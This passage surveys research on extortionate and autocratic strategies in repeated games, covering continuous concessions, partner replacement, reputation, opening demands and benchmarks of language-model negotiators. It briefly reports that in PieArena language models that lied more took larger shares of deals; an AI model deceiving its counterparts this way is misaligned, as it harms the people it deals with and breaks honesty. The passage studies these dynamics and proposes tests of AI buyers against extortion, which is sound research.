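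But Alice may not need an exact ratio. Dimou and McAvoy also describe strategies that keep the two scores within a region on one side of a line. Their examples are variations on a generous strategy with a factor of two, and a selfish opponent still does best by cooperating fully. If an extortioner used the same method, a test for an exact fit to the ZD formula could miss her.

### A range of offers

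In most negotiations a party can concede any amount, but this does not protect Bob from extortion. In *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) proved that Alice can enforce an extortionate ratio even if Bob has infinitely many levels of concession and she uses only two, nothing and the maximum. They call any strategy that enforces a linear relation between the scores autocratic, because the determinants behind the name "zero-determinant" apply only to games with two moves.

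Suppose that a concession of size y, between 0 and 1, lowers the giver's payoff by y and raises the receiver's by 3y. In an endless game, Alice can extort Bob, averaging twice his payoff, by conceding fully with probability 5y/7 after he concedes y and otherwise conceding nothing. If he always concedes fully, she averages 2.29 and he averages 1.14. If he always concedes half, both averages halve. If both always conceded fully, each would average 2. When the game can end, McAvoy and Hauert's condition for this example is that δ, the probability of another round, is at least 5/7, which gives an expected length of at least 3.5 rounds.

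All-or-nothing concessions can be wasteful. In one of McAvoy and Hauert's examples, the benefit of a concession levels off while its cost keeps rising. Two players get 0.91 each if both concede the maximum, but 2.39 each if both concede a moderate amount.

Extra options for Bob can also make Alice's task harder. Dimou and McAvoy analyse a game with a small concession, which costs 1 and gives 3, and a large one, which costs 2.5 and gives 4. By their formula, extortion with a factor of two needs an expected length of 7 rounds in this game, twice the length needed when only the small concession is available. They also show that a computer can efficiently check whether a relation is enforceable and construct a strategy that enforces it, so an automated extortioner would not have to work out the mathematics for each new kind of deal.

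All these calculations require Alice to know how much Bob loses by making each concession and how much he gains by receiving one. In a real negotiation, he may keep this private. Without a good estimate of his losses, she cannot fix the ratio of their gains, although she can still reward large concessions more than small ones.

### Unequal power and the option to leave

A player also has more control over the division when their cooperation is worth more than the other player's. In another of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, Alice can give up 1 point to give Bob 3, while Bob can give up 1 to give her only 2. If both always cooperate, she gets 1 point and he gets 2. By the paper's formula, Alice can force equal scores if δ is at least 3/4, but Bob cannot. If she does so and Bob always cooperates, she cooperates three quarters of the time and both average 1.25 points.

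Hilbe and colleagues tested a different kind of power, the ability to replace a partner, in their 2016 experiment with 167 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. In each group, one "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the 2013 experiment. In 17 groups, nobody could change partners. In the other 29, a third single player waited without earning anything, and after every ten rounds the double player alone could swap one of the active partners for the one waiting.

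The researchers classed a double player as an extortioner if the double player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the most cooperative partner earned more than the least cooperative one. Only one of the 17 double players without the replacement option met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it.

| Groups with replacement | Double player's cooperation | Partners' cooperation | Double player's payoff | Partners' payoff |
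|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 37.1% | 59.2% | €0.271 | €0.161 |
| No extortioner | 51.9% | 51.9% | €0.221 | €0.221 |

The payoffs are per interaction. On average, the extortioners' gain over the mutual-defection payoff was 2.8 times their partners' gain, close to the ratio for the strong extortionate program in 2013. The extortioners still earned less than the €0.30 that steady mutual cooperation would have given each side.

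This definition of extortion is looser than Press and Dyson's. About three quarters of the double players rewarded cooperation whether or not they could replace partners. The replacement option mainly increased the share who cooperated less than their partners, from 3 of 17 to 15 of 29. It also gave double players a punishment that a ZD strategy lacks. When a partner had cooperated half the time or less, they replaced that partner in 51.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% for more cooperative partners. A few single players tried to resist an extortioner, and most of them were soon replaced.

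In this experiment, both the option to leave and the supply of other partners helped the extortioner, because only the double player could use them. Giving the option to the target should have the opposite effect. If Bob can earn v points a round elsewhere, the largest factor that Alice can demand without losing him is

(12 − 2v)/(3(v − 1)).

If Bob can average 1.5 points elsewhere, her extortion factor can be at most 6. The limit falls to 2.67 if he can get 2 points, and to 1.56 if he can get 2.5. If he can easily find an honest partner with whom he would average 3 points, she has to offer an even split. Bob can use this defence without recognising extortion, since he only has to compare his average score with what he could get elsewhere. This is a calculation from the theory, which the experiment did not test.

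### Reputation

D'Arcangelo and colleagues found that a public record can make extortion possible, even though a bad reputation might be expected to drive partners away and so protect targets. In their experiment, 112 students in Trento played a game with two unequal roles, Alice and Bob. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points. Only the player in Alice's role could earn more, and she was tempted to defect, while the player in Bob's role did best to cooperate if she cooperated. The students kept their roles for at least 20 rounds but met a random partner in each round.

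In one version, Bob saw only what his current partner had done in the previous round, so he could not tell from a single defection whether that partner cooperated 75% of the time or never. If Bob punished every defection, Alice gained nothing from defecting, and if he punished none, she would do best by always defecting. Extortion could not be part of a Nash equilibrium in either case.

In the other version, he saw how often Alice had cooperated across all earlier rounds. He could then tolerate a cooperation rate of, say, 75% and refuse anything lower. This gave Alice a reason to keep to that rate, so extortion could be part of an equilibrium.

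| What Bob saw | Players in Alice's role | Averaged more than 4, choosing each move | Averaged more than 4, using a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last move | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall cooperation rate | 29 | 10 | 17 |

The last column comes from a second part of the experiment, in which students wrote down a strategy and a computer played it for them. When the full record was visible in this part, the median player in Alice's role averaged 4.14 points, more than mutual cooperation would have given.

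Students also tried to extort when it could not work, but it is unclear how many did. D'Arcangelo and colleagues report that 63% of those whose partners saw only the last move used an extortionate strategy when choosing each move. That figure includes anyone who cooperated at least a quarter of the time but not always. Their most common cooperation rate was 95%, which could also reflect a single defection made as an experiment or by mistake.

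The record protected Bob from the worst treatment. Among players in his role whose strategies the researchers could identify, none insisted on full cooperation, and the most common minimum was 50%. When the students chose each move, players who had cooperated more than 75% of the time received more cooperation if their full record was visible, and those below 75% received less. A reputation therefore helped moderate extortioners and hurt severe ones. It might have protected the targets better if they had agreed on a higher minimum.

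*PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 negotiations in which language models reached a mutually beneficial deal on several issues. The side with the better reputation score tended to take a smaller share of the gains, by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, while the side that lied more took 1.9 points more. These are associations within individual deals, so accepting a smaller share might still be worthwhile if later partners reward a good reputation.

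*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiations among several language models. When the agents set their own criteria for trusting each other, they gave the most weight to consistency and compromise. A patient extortioner could score well on consistency because her strategy never changes, so she would only have to hide how little she compromises.

### Proposals and threats

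Stated proposals should help Bob, because he can see what Alice is asking for without estimating it from dozens of moves. But an ambitious opening demand can pull the final deal towards it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over several issues at once. Models told their counterpart's preferences took them into account early and accurately in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements and mattered more than how much each side valued the different issues.

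The models also did not consistently ask for something they valued in return for concessions. Requiring them to state such a trade before each offer made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. Whoever opens with the more extreme demand probably has an advantage against agents like these. Cosentino and colleagues did not test a partner that extorts the same agent over a series of deals, so it is unknown how much this advantage would add to an extortioner's gains.

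Explicit threats could help either side. Alice could tell Bob that she will return only part of his cooperation, instead of leaving him to learn it slowly. Bob could announce that he will refuse anything but an even split. There seems to be no experiment that adds such threats to a ZD strategy. The closest evidence is from Zhejiang, where people gave in to an extortioner most when they had plenty of time and knew it was a fixed computer program. This suggests that a threat would help Alice if Bob believed she could not change course, but her words alone would not prove that.

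### Language models that meet the same supplier again

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) comes closer to the work of a real bargaining agent. A language model runs a simulated online business for a year and buys from the same suppliers many times. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each product, which stays the same across negotiations. If a supplier has accepted 80, 76 and then 75, the agent can infer that the minimum is no higher than 75 and open the next negotiation there or lower. The agent has to keep its own record of prices because the simulation does not show past deals again. The benchmark measures skill within each negotiation separately from how quickly the agent brings prices down over the year.

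A supplier with a fixed minimum is easier to deal with than an extortioner. The agent can push the price down to the minimum without losing future cooperation, whereas an extortioner makes her later concessions depend on what the agent has given her. Some suppliers in the benchmark are fraudulent and inflate their minimum price, so an agent that trusts its best past price settles for a bad deal. An extortioner could exploit the same trust, since an agent that has only ever received a third of her gain might come to treat that share as normal.

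No published study seems to have tested language models against an extortionate strategy in repeated bargaining with offers or messages. One could do this by adapting a buyer-supplier simulation to include some suppliers that match only part of the buyer's concessions and some honest ones whose costs sometimes rise. The model acting as buyer would then have to judge whether a higher price is an unfair demand or reflects an honest supplier's higher costs.
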